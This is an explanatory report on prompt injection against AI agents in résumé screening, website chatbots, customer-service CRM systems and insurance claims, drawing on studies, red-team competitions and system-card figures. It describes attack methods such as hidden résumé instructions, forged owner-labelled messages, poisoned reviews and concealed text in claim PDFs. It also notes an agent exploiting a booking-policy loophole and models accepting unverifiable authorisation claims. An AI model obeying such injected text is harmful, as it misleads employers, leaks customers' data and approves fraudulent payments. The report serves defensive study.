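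Recruiters and vendors mostly say that the trick no longer works. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been "okay" two years earlier but were now incredibly slim, and the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto could not think of a legitimate tracking system on which it would work. Both have reason to discourage applicants from trying it, and Leaming's firm has discovered some prompts only after they had worked. Laboratory tests suggest that the trick can work in some conditions. According to the summary in *ResumeShield* (2026), hidden self-promotion raises an applicant's rank when candidates are similar and few people do it, but stops working once many do.

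These applicants are the largest group yet observed trying to mislead businesses' AI through a public form. Unlike the intruders who took Instagram accounts or CRM data, they give their real names. Some may not know that their résumés contain hidden text. Tianlong Chen, who worked on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that applicants may have used templates that already contained it, and Leaming suspects that some recruiters and résumé services add it to improve their own results. An employer that automatically rejects every flagged résumé may therefore reject some people for text that someone else added.

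### Chatbots on 10,417 websites

Kaya and colleagues measured how many website chatbots were open to manipulation, but not how often anyone tried to manipulate them. They studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without much technical knowledge. They found 10,417 sites using these plugins in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 38.3 million domains. By April 2025, the number of sites had reached 17,474.

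The training that makes a chatbot prioritize the site owner's instructions depends on labels that mark each message as coming from the owner, the visitor or a tool. Eight of the plugins, installed on about 8,000 of the sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it, as Eurostar's chatbot did. A visitor could therefore send their own words labelled as the chatbot's or, with seven of the eight plugins, as the owner's instructions.

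The researchers used this flaw, with safeguards such as a way for owners to opt out, to ask 300 live chatbots for their standing instructions. A plain request succeeded in 1% of cases and a forged message in about 55%. Most of the instructions they collected were near-copies of templates, and 97% included a rule to decline unrelated questions. Website owners evidently rely on the vendor's defaults, so those defaults are very important.

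The makers of the most popular plugin, which accounted for roughly half of the affected sites, fixed the flaw within about two months of the researchers' report in October 2024. The makers of the second most popular replied that some customers' set-ups depended on being able to change messages, and only added a warning to the logs. By April 2025 the seven unrepaired plugins were running on about 5,700 sites, so growth in their use had offset some of the benefit of the fix.

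Another weakness allowed indirect injection. Fifteen plugins could copy a website's text into the chatbot's reference material without separating the owner's product descriptions from customers' comments. Anyone able to post a review could therefore get text into the model's input.

Kaya and colleagues report that about 13% of online shops had exposed their chatbots in this way. They randomly chose 100 shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews, and 13 had chatbots that could repeat details from them. Because the sample is small, the true share among that plugin's shops could plausibly be between 8% and 21%, and shops using other plugins may differ. The researchers asked only about existing reviews and planted nothing. They think the 13% figure is too low, since they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers.

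A site can be exposed in this way without anyone having exploited it. *Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, mentions one example of poisoned content among 28 sites but doesn't describe it. Some people also seem to have used shops' chatbots to write computer code at the owner's expense. The most popular plugin's new templates forbid coding, and Kaya and colleagues think this was probably a response to abuse that customers had reported.

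### Testing the plugins' design

Kaya and colleagues tested how much these weaknesses mattered by building a copy of a typical shop's chatbot and running it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the owner's instructions and the label on the attacker's message, and repeated each test ten times.

When the attacker wanted free coding help, the message's apparent sender and the strictness of the chatbot's instructions both made a large difference. On OpenAI's models, a message forged to look like the owner's succeeded 98% of the time against loose instructions, 62% against stricter ones and 24% against instructions that explicitly banned coding. When the same request was correctly labelled as a visitor's, it succeeded about 10% of the time against loose instructions, averaged over all 11 models, and never against the stricter ones.

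Stricter general instructions gave no such protection to tools. In another test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in the company's internal message channel. An ordinary visitor's message succeeded in about 37% of attempts, however strict the owner's general instructions were. The success rate varied widely by model, from almost zero with OpenAI's to 100% with Google's. A rule about which topics a chatbot may discuss doesn't cover when it may use a tool. Adding specific rules for each tool cut the success rate by 40% to 75%, which would not be enough for a tool that resets passwords.

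The researchers also tested a malicious product review that tried to make the chatbot advertise a competitor to the next customer. The attack succeeded least often, in roughly 10% of attempts, when the plugin labelled the review as material from a tool. Some plugins instead attached such material to the owner's instructions, which raised the success rate to more than 30%. In that arrangement, the attack worked more often on several of the more capable models than on small ones, probably because the more capable models follow instructions more faithfully.

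The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates will have changed. The design advice should last longer, because a plugin can keep the conversation on its own server and label outside text as untrusted whichever model it uses. The team also built a tool that finds customer comments on a page so that the owner can exclude them. The tool costs about five cents a page and made one mistake across ten shops.

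### What the counts say about ordinary exposure

Zhang and colleagues counted people who tried to influence a system, but did not find out whether they succeeded. Kaya and colleagues measured how many systems a stranger could influence, not whether anyone had tried. The 1% and 13% figures therefore can't be meaningfully multiplied together.

The likely harm was usually modest in both cases. A hidden list of skills might win an applicant an interview, and most of the website chatbots could only reply with text. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, 144 chatbots had them enabled, about 2% of the sites using the plugin. On 42 of these, the site owners had built their own tools, which apparently included order lookups, database access and password recovery. The share of chatbots with tools has probably grown since, and a flaw in such a chatbot could expose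 an account as well as produce an embarrassing answer.

Owners would have trouble noticing an attack. None of the eight plugins showed forged messages in the owner's control panel at the time of the study, and most of those that copied website text didn't show which passages the chatbot had used. Some chatbots leaked email addresses and past support conversations even without an attack, because owners had not removed personal details from the material they loaded.

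The website figures are not evidence that the large platforms Kaya and colleagues left out are either vulnerable or safe. The researchers considered those platforms generally less prone to these flaws but didn't measure them.

The résumé figure is an equally poor guide to support tickets and lead forms, which neither study counted. Every applicant benefits from a more favourable judgement, so many people have a reason to mislead the agent. Most people who report a broken product or ask for a price have nothing to gain by doing so. Attempts are probably rarer in support tickets and lead forms, but the agent may have access to the whole customer database, so a single success could do far more damage than an undeserved interview.

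## Controlled experiments on hiring and customer service agents

Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of real résumés but couldn't tell whether it had helped anyone. Experiments can test this more directly by having a model screen the same résumé with and without the hidden text.

### One dishonest applicant among ten

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 an advertisement for an IT support job and ten invented résumés to rank. They added one sentence to some of the résumés, either praise for the applicant or an instruction to the model about the ranking. Neither version claimed any new skill or experience. They ran the test over 100 rounds, shuffling the résumés each time.

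When all ten applicants had five years' experience and only one résumé contained the sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that applicant up by about four places on average, whether the sentence was praise or an instruction. The applicant's rank improved in about 86% of rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, praise improved the rank in only 7% of rounds, but an instruction improved it in 60%.

Baxi and colleagues then gave five of the applicants ten years' experience. Adding an instruction to a less experienced applicant's résumé moved that applicant up 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. If the more experienced applicants normally took the top five places, the others would average eighth, and moving up 6.5 places from there would put an applicant first or second. Adding praise instead moved the applicant up 3 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and had no effect with GPT-4o-mini.

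The advantage shrank as more applicants used the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had almost disappeared once eight of the ten applicants used the sentence. A simple example explains most of this. Suppose ten applicants are equally good, and the model ranks everyone who uses the sentence above everyone who doesn't, with random order within each group. If nobody uses the sentence, each applicant's average place is 5.5.

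| Applicants using the sentence | Their average place | Their gain | Average place of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | – |

In the example, an applicant who is the only one to use the sentence gains 4.5 places, close to the 4.2 that applicants gained from praise with DeepSeek-V3.2. When everyone uses it, they still compete for the same ten places, so nobody gains. The advantage faded faster in the experiment than in the example, perhaps because a sentence on nearly every résumé no longer seems to distinguish anyone.

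Baxi and colleagues didn't measure the effect on honest applicants, but in the example, honest applicants lose more as hidden text becomes more common. An employer therefore can't wait for it to become so common that it stops working. If 1% of applicants hide text, most of them would have few rivals doing the same, which is when it works best. The experiment covers only one job and two fairly weak models. Real applicants also mostly hide text listing skills and experience, which Baxi and colleagues deliberately left out.

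### Which kinds of hidden text work

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared several kinds of hidden text: instructions, keywords, invented work experience and false statements that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. They paired real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and had models rate 150 of the pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if it raised the rating.

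Mu and colleagues tested twelve model set-ups. False requirements worked best on most of them, reaching a 97.5% success rate with GPT-4o mini. Invented experience beat plain instructions in ten set-ups. Keywords usually did worst, with success rates between 7% and 23% in ten set-ups. Some of the lowest rates may be partly due to chance, because models don't always give the same rating twice.

A hidden list of skills seldom changed the result, which suggests that many real applicants are using a weak method. An invented job would help more often, but it is an ordinary lie that an employer can discover by calling the company listed.

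Attacks succeeded far less often when a model reasoned more before answering. Against GPT-5 mini, they succeeded about 95% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting and about 20% at its high setting. Reasoning costs money, so an employer who reduces it to save on thousands of applications may make the screening much easier to manipulate.

People disagree about who suits a job, so a higher rating is not always wrong. Three people with hiring experience rated 61 of the pairs and agreed fully on only 20, of which 19 were rejections. Without an attack, the models also rejected about 95% of those 19 candidates, but attacks moved 42% of them into one of the matching categories. The sample is small, but it shows that hidden text can promote candidates whom all three raters had rejected.

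The models' decisions also differed without any attack. On the same 463 pairs, one model accepted 80% of candidates and another accepted 20%. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model would affect the decision more than anything hidden in a résumé.

### Who may change the hiring rules

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four newer models whose weights anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding or removing particular qualifications, and ran each test 20 times.

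They first tested how accurately the models judged résumés without manipulation. Removing three required qualifications lowered a résumé's score out of 100 for nearly every job. But when the models had to either shortlist or reject the applicant, the same change reduced shortlisting in only 14% of jobs with Nemotron-3-Ultra, compared with 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When comparing two résumés, all four models favoured whichever came second. With two of the models, the stronger résumé lost more than half the time when it came first. An employer who tests only for manipulation would miss these errors, which probably affect far more applicants than manipulation does.

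Roy and colleagues then tested whether models respected the limits on each role's authority in a company. Only an HR administrator, not an ordinary recruiter, could waive a requirement. Models given only the hiring rule obeyed a recruiter's unauthorised request about 65% of the time. Adding rules about who could do what cut this to 6%. Replacing each space in the recruiter's text with a special character, so that the model could tell it apart from the company's instructions, cut the rate to about 1%. With both protections, three of the four models still obeyed every authorised request.

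Instructions inside a résumé were harder to control. Roy and colleagues report that warnings and marking cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but not for every model. Marking worked well for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the embedded instructions even with marking. A deployer who changes models therefore has to test the protections again.

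The audit used prepared attacks without rewriting them to get past the protections. It therefore probably overstates how well the protections work, because in CAISI's tests, attacks written for a particular model worked far better than existing ones.

### Customers who ask for other people's data

A dishonest customer may be able to get confidential information from an agent just by asking for it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would answer questions they should refuse. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, filled two copies of its CRM with more than 80,000 invented records and connected nine models to them. Simulated customers asked for other customers' contact details or orders, internal business figures and confidential company knowledge.

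The agents' highest refusal rate was 2.9%, and several models never refused. When the researchers told the agents to protect confidential information, refus rates rose to 63% with GPT-4o-mini, 34% with GPT-4o and 24% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stayed below 12% with Meta's Llama models. Refusal rates fell again for most models in longer conversations.

The added instruction also made some agents less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on two kinds of customer-facing task fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o-mini, which refused most often, stayed at 8.5%, so it was already one of the least useful models before the instruction was added.

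These models date from 2025 or earlier. The near-zero figure is a slightly unfair measure of them because the agents had not yet been told that anything was confidential. The test also gave them search tools covering the whole database. Where ordinary software limits searches to the logged-in customer's account, whether the agent would share other people's records hardly matters. The results are more worrying for internal figures and procedures, which are harder to separate from the material an agent needs to answer questions.

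A company's written rules can also have gaps. In a benchmark of airline customer service, the agent was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy booking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). Anthropic called the solution legitimate. But an agent that can find such exceptions for an honest customer might also find them for a dishonest one, so a business that wants to prevent all changes should enforce the rule in its booking software.

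### Competitions with thousands of attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. Indirect attacks, the kind that could reach an agent through a lead form or résumé, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

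*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

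Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with those from the earlier competition because the models and scoring differed. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on real-world vulnerability to a single message. Participants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger filling in a form would have neither advantage. But the concealment rule lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and nearly half of those attempts didn't count because its final message revealed something. An attacker may not care about concealment if the agent runs at night and nobody reads its messages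 until morning.

Attacks that defeated one model also worked on others. Those that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to know which model a business used.

### How far current models have improved

AI companies publish results of this kind in system cards, their safety reports on new models. The results have improved a great deal since mid-2025, when a selection of attacks from the first competition broke most models almost every time within ten tries. By that November, in what appears to be the same test, ten strong attempts broke Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases and 100 attempts broke it in 63%, while some rivals' rates reached 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic stopped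 using the test in 2026 because newer Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score, TechFeed reports.

The replacement, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, failed 0.5% and 5.5% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. A true failure rate of up to about 2% could still produce no failures in a sample of that size.

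In OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6, indirect attacks on the Sol version succeeded far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct attacks. Luna had the lowest indirect rate of the three versions, at 2.94%. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their results can't be used to compare the safety of their models.

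The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding setting. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A deployer could learn very little from the coding result about a claims agent that has to click through an old insurance system.

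Newer models have come out since these tests, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Resistance to indirect injection had already improved again in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that month's system card. But the commentary also describes a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1, its tendency to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This matters for support agents because much account fraud begins with someone claiming to be the account's owner.

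### How a small failure rate adds up

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, and an attacker sends 20 free support tickets a day for 30 days. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 600 attempts is 1 − 0.998^600, or about 70%. The attacker would reach a 50% chance after about 346 tickets, or after about 18 at 3.77%, the indirect rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

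The independence assumption usually overstates the danger. Comparing its predictions with Anthropic's published results shows roughly how large the error is.

| Model | Success after one attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 (newer test) | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (newer test) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

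The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An average failure rate of 0.2% could mean that every agent fails once in 500 attempts, or that most agents never fail and a few fail often. In the second case, an attacker could send thousands of tickets to a well-protected business without success. But a person who learns from each failed attempt may do better than the formula predicts.

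Attackers can also spread their attempts across many businesses. If someone sends one submission to each of 1,000 companies and the average success rate is 0.2%, they can expect about two successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Nobody has shown that the laboratory rate holds in real deployments, but if it does, a criminal might be content with a rate that seems negligible to any one company.

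### What defences gain and what they cost

Mu and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off for résumé screening. They tested a warning in the model's instructions, extra training that taught a model to recognise instructions that don't belong in a document, and the two together. The table shows the results averaged over their four kinds of hidden text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary candidates accepted |
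|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46.2% |
| Warning | 32% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 27% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16% | 26.8% |

The most effective defense increased false rejections by 19.4%, according to Mu and colleagues, but that figure is a share of all candidates. It equals about 42% of the honest candidates whom the undefended model would have accepted. Some of those candidates may have deserved rejection, since the experienced human raters were strict too. Still, an employer using this defense would turn away a great many honest people to stop a few dishonest ones. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text, as Zhang and colleagues did, looks like a much better tradeoff.

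The defences' effectiveness also varied with the type of attack. In the same comparison, false job requirements succeeded about 81% of the time with or without the warning. Extra training reduced this to 55%, and the two together reduced it to 41%. An employer could probably do better by keeping the real requirements in a separate record that nothing in a résumé can alter.

Providers also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters that look for suspicious text. In the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker as a "meaningful risk". The article also describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information flow control. This method tracks where data came from and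 uses fixed rules, rather than the model's judgement, to limit what untrusted data may influence.

Fixed rules would also block unauthorised waivers. Roy and colleagues cut these to about 1% by explaining the permissions to the model, and software that accepted waivers only from an administrator's login would remove the rest. Roy and colleagues agree that the application has to enforce permissions for important actions. They didn't test whether marking untrusted text makes a model worse at judging honest résumés.

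### The rest of the deployment

A successful injection may do little or great harm in a real business, depending on what the agent can access. Competition organisers design each scenario so that the agent has the tool the attacker needs, but a deployer can remove that tool. If a support agent can't issue refunds, even a 5% injection success rate produces no fraudulent refunds. A 0.2% rate may still be too risky for an agent that can read every customer's file.

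The difficulty and risk of trying again also differ between sectors. A visitor to a website chatbot sees each answer immediately and can adjust the next message, much as the competitors could. Someone who fills in a lead form may never learn what the agent did. Job applicants give their names and usually get one chance per vacancy, and a recruiter who notices the trick can reject them. These differences affect how many people will try, but success rates don't reflect them.

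None of the three résumé experiments included a recruiter making the final decision. A recruiter might catch many of the models' mistakes, but Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. In all 93 cases in their own audit where an attack reversed a model's decision, the model gave a faulty justification, such as a claim that the applicant met a requirement they did not meet. A recruiter who read only the summary could easily approve the decision. One who checked the stated reasons against the résumé would have a good chance of noticing the error, but would have to do much of the reading that the employer bought the agent to avoid.

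## Fraud figures and regulators' surveys on insurance claims

There are more official figures on insurance than on hiring because insurers count the fraud they detect and regulators survey insurers about their use of AI. These figures are useful evidence about false claims but poor evidence about attacks on AI agents.

### From first notice to payment

A claim begins with the first notice, when someone tells the insurer about a loss. For example, a driver might report a dented door in the insurer's app. The insurer checks that the policy covers the damage and collects evidence, such as photographs, a repair estimate or medical records. It then sorts the claim by value, complexity and suspicion, a step called triage. A small, ordinary claim may go straight to payment. Others go to an adjuster, who assesses the loss, and suspicious ones go to fraud investigators.

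AI can take part in most of these steps. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarises surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators work together. Car insurers' most common use of AI in claims is to give adjusters information, which nearly half do. They also use it to assign claims to staff, evaluate pictures of damage and help set the amount to pay. Home insurers most commonly use it to help recover money from whoever caused the loss. Insurers also use fraud models to refer suspicious claims for investigation and to pick out low-risk claims for faster handling.

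A dishonest claimant would probably want fast handling most, because an adjuster may then never look closely at the file. If the agent's job is to approve small payments, the claimant needs only one wrong approval and does not have to make the agent misuse a tool or send out data. An agent that reads claimants' documents, opens policy files and issues payments has all three properties that Meta's design rule warns against combining.

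### Claimants, repairers and doctors

A policyholder is usually easier to trace than someone who fills in a sales form, who can invent a name. The policyholder has usually given the insurer a name and address before the loss, and has to say where to send the money. An insurer that discovers a false claim can refuse to pay and report the claimant to the police. Repeated attempts are also harder, since a tenth claim for a dented door in one year would look suspicious even with convincing photographs.

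Other people who send in documents don't fit this description. The other driver in a collision has no contract with the insurer and may claim through a lawyer. Garages send estimates and invoices, and doctors send medical records. A garage or clinic that deals with the same insurer all year could submit hundreds of files without seeming unusual and learn from which ones the insurer paid. Such a business is easy to identify, but it is otherwise better placed than a policyholder to work out how an agent behaves.

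US health insurers evidently worry about fraud by medical providers. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) covers an NAIC survey of 93 companies. For individual health plans, 39 listed AI for detecting fraud by medical providers, and 38 listed it for detecting and referring suspect claims. Another 18 entries concerned criminal rings, which may use stolen provider or member identities. An insurer can't rule out the use of stolen identities by checking only that a policy and name match.

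Providers also ask insurers to approve some treatments in advance. For individual plans, 52 companies reported using AI to approve these requests and nine reported using it to deny them. Some companies use AI to check whether medical records meet clinical criteria. Leaving refusals to people protects patients from wrongful denials by a machine, but it also makes a person less likely to see a wrongful approval, which is the mistake an attacker would try to cause.

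### What the surveys of insurers measured

The NAIC surveyed four kinds of insurer between 2021 and 2025. The last three columns of the table count companies that were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it.

| Insurance | Survey year | States | Insurers | Any AI | AI in claims | AI in fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 9 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Home | 2023 | 10 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
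| Life | 2023 | 14 | 161 | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| Health | 2025 | 16 | 93 | 84% | 54% | 65% |

The figures overstate how many insurers were using AI. Mondaq (2022) reported from a regulators' meeting that 70% of car insurers used AI in claims, ten percentage points below the share in the table. The samples also consist mainly of larger insurers. A car insurer, for example, had to write more than $75 million in premiums to be included.

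Differences between lines of insurance are hard to interpret. The car survey took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the health survey four years later. Some common statistical models counted as AI in the life and health surveys but not in the car and home surveys. The health total is also uncertain, because Cole and colleagues put it at 78 companies and Humphreys at 86, or 92%. Humphreys also gives a figure of 62% for claims, but this appears to be a share of models in use, not of insurers.

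In the health survey, 29 of the 76 companies that sell individual plans listed automatic decisions on claims that AI judged not to be fraudulent. Some of the 29 may only have been planning this, since the survey often grouped planned uses with current ones. Cole and colleagues found that AI in claims and fraud work more often supports a human decision than replaces it.

European figures from June 2023 are lower. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, reports in its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) that 78 of 209 insurers (37%) said they used AI in claims management and 82 (39%) in fraud detection. EIOPA warned that some insurers may have counted expected uses as well as current ones. It also found relatively high levels of automation in approving and denying claims.

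Most of the insurers' AI at the time consisted of simpler methods, such as regressions and decision trees, that work on fixed fields such as the age of a car or the cost of a repair. A claimant can lie in those fields but can't give these methods instructions, because they don't interpret language. An insurer can therefore use them to pay many claims automatically without any exposure to prompt injection.

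Language models have since become common. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covered 347 insurers in 25 countries, accounting for an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). About 65% already used generative AI, and another 23% planned to within three years. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

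Insurers had mostly started with internal work. EIOPA (2026) classed 64% of the reported uses as back-office tools, including ones that extract data from invoices and medical reports. These tools are still exposed to outsiders' text, because garages and clinics write these documents. But a tool that only copies figures into a file can do less damage than one that pays the invoice.

Agents were much rarer, making up 84 (about 9%) of the 957 uses that insurers described, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most of the 84 were at an early stage; 49 were for customer-facing work and 35 for back-office work. The uses already in operation included chatbots that give information about claims. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, thought that using agents outside closely controlled situations would be "a very bold choice" compared with the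 rest of the market.

American insurers seem similarly cautious. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told state regulators in August 2026 that AI agents were mostly in early pilots and low-stakes roles, such as answering common questions. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), this was an impression from conversations with companies. AM Best had no formal process for collecting the information, and Imsirovic had seen little written documentation.

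This caution may not last. In November, the US insurer Allstate said it was planning a personal AI agent for customers (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). European insurers expect wider use of agents in claims within three to five years.

### Counts of altered photographs and documents

Insurers often pay claims based on pictures, without seeing the damaged property. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that image models can now fabricate photorealistic pictures of this kind. However, the most widely reported fraud figures don't measure how often people fabricate them.

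Aviva, a large British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, a record for the company. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that fraudsters were using AI to fake accident scenes, alter documents and exaggerate damage. The total covers suspect claims in general, but OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), another machine-written entry in its incident monitor, wrongly attributes the whole amount to AI-made evidence.

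The record is also a weak measure of how much fraud has grown. Aviva had bought brands from Direct Line, another insurer, and included their claims in its figures. It has also been using AI to look for fraud, and a company that searches harder will find more fraud even if its customers commit no more of it.

Thomas reports in *Fake damage and imaginary watches* that Admiral, an insurer based in Cardiff, recorded 71% more fraud in 2025 than in 2024 and partly blamed AI. Admiral released a picture of a damaged Land Rover to which someone had added an AI-generated number plate. A similar picture with a different plate had appeared in a duplicate claim. This is good evidence that claimants use AI to alter photos, but "partly" leaves unclear how much of the increase was due to AI.

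Across the UK, insurers detected £1.16 billion of fraudulent claims in 98,400 cases in 2024, according to Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*. The number of cases rose 12% but their total value rose only 2%, so the average value per case fell about 9%. This could be because cheap editing tools encourage people to exaggerate small claims, but it could equally be because insurers are getting better at catching small frauds. The totals don't record how people committed the frauds.

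Estimates that include undetected fraud are much larger and harder to check. Insurance Business reports an estimate that motor fraud adds £50 to £60 to each British policy. Across 33 million vehicles, this comes to between £1.65 billion and £1.98 billion, well above the total fraud detected across all types of insurance.

Some of the figures conflict. *Can you spot the fake claim?*, published by SAS, which sells data and AI software, puts the average fake claim at £84,000, while the UK totals imply about £11,800 and Aviva's about £12,700. SAS also repeats a statement that one in seven claims is proven fraudulent. At that rate, the 98,400 British cases would imply only about 690,000 insurance claims of all kinds in a year, which seems far too few for a country with 33 million vehicles as well as insured homes and holidays.

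Hever (2026), in *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, puts annual US fraud losses at $308 billion, which supposedly add about $700 to each family's premiums. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 440 million families, more than the number of people in the United States. The two figures probably come from different estimates, or much of the loss falls on someone other than families. Neither measures fraud involving AI, although the article uses them to introduce that subject.

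Insurers have reasons to publicise fraud, since publicity may deter other claimants and helps to explain rising premiums. Companies that sell detection software have a more direct interest in publicising it. Admiral's pictures show that the problem is real, but to estimate a reliable rate, someone would need to check a random sample of claims for altered evidence and publish the result, as Zhang and colleagues did for hidden text in résumés.

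### Text aimed at the claims agent

The false number plate in Admiral's example could mislead an adjuster as easily as a model. An instruction to the AI in a claim file works only if a language model reads the file, and an adjuster who noticed it would have good reason to suspect fraud.

The insurer also needs different defences against false photographs and hidden text. To catch a false photograph, it can inspect the car, ask the garage or compare the picture with those in earlier claims. None of these checks would reveal hidden text in a letter about a genuine accident with genuine photographs. Against hidden text, the insurer can compare the visible page with the extracted text and enforce payment limits in ordinary software that the model can't override.

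Suppliers of insurance software already expect such attacks. Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent*, written for developers, uses the example of a demand letter, in which a claimant or their lawyer says what the insurer should pay. An attacker might hide text in the PDF to override the insurer's own report, extract data or redirect the agent. Guidewire recommends two layers of defence. The first is to tell the model that all claim documents are untrusted and that it must refuse instructions in them. Guidewire is right not to rely on this alone, since most of the attacks that worked in Mu and colleagues' résumé tests still worked after a warning.

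Guidewire's advice does not describe an actual incident. A general web search in late 2026 found no confirmed case of a claimant manipulating an insurer's AI with injected text, and no substantial test of such attacks on claims agents. Such a search could easily miss a court file or an article in a specialist journal.

The closest thing to a test on an insurance claim is ClaimPilot (2026), a self-published leaderboard that compared two agents on one invented claim for a delayed flight. The uploaded evidence contained a hidden instruction. One agent held the claim for investigation and scored 93.9%, while the other approved it and scored 6.1%. The agents were labelled "demo" and "risky", so the second may well have been built to fail. Testing two such agents on one claim doesn't show how a real insurer's system would perform.

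Insurance claims are more like lending than hiring. Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) studied prompt injection against agents that assess loan applications. A lender's agent may receive the applicant's bank statement, free-text notes and data from an outside identity-checking service together. A claims file has a similar mixture but more authors, and the person who benefits from a wrong decision may have written only one of the documents.

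### Why so few cases are public

The surveys support the simplest explanation, that few insurers have given agents much power. If a model only summarises a file for an adjuster, an injection has to mislead the adjuster too. This protection depends on how carefully the adjuster reads, and Imsirovic told regulators that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question a result. Tools that give agents more power are spreading. Imsirovic cited British government research which found that the number of servers that let agents make payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year, though these were not specific to insurance.

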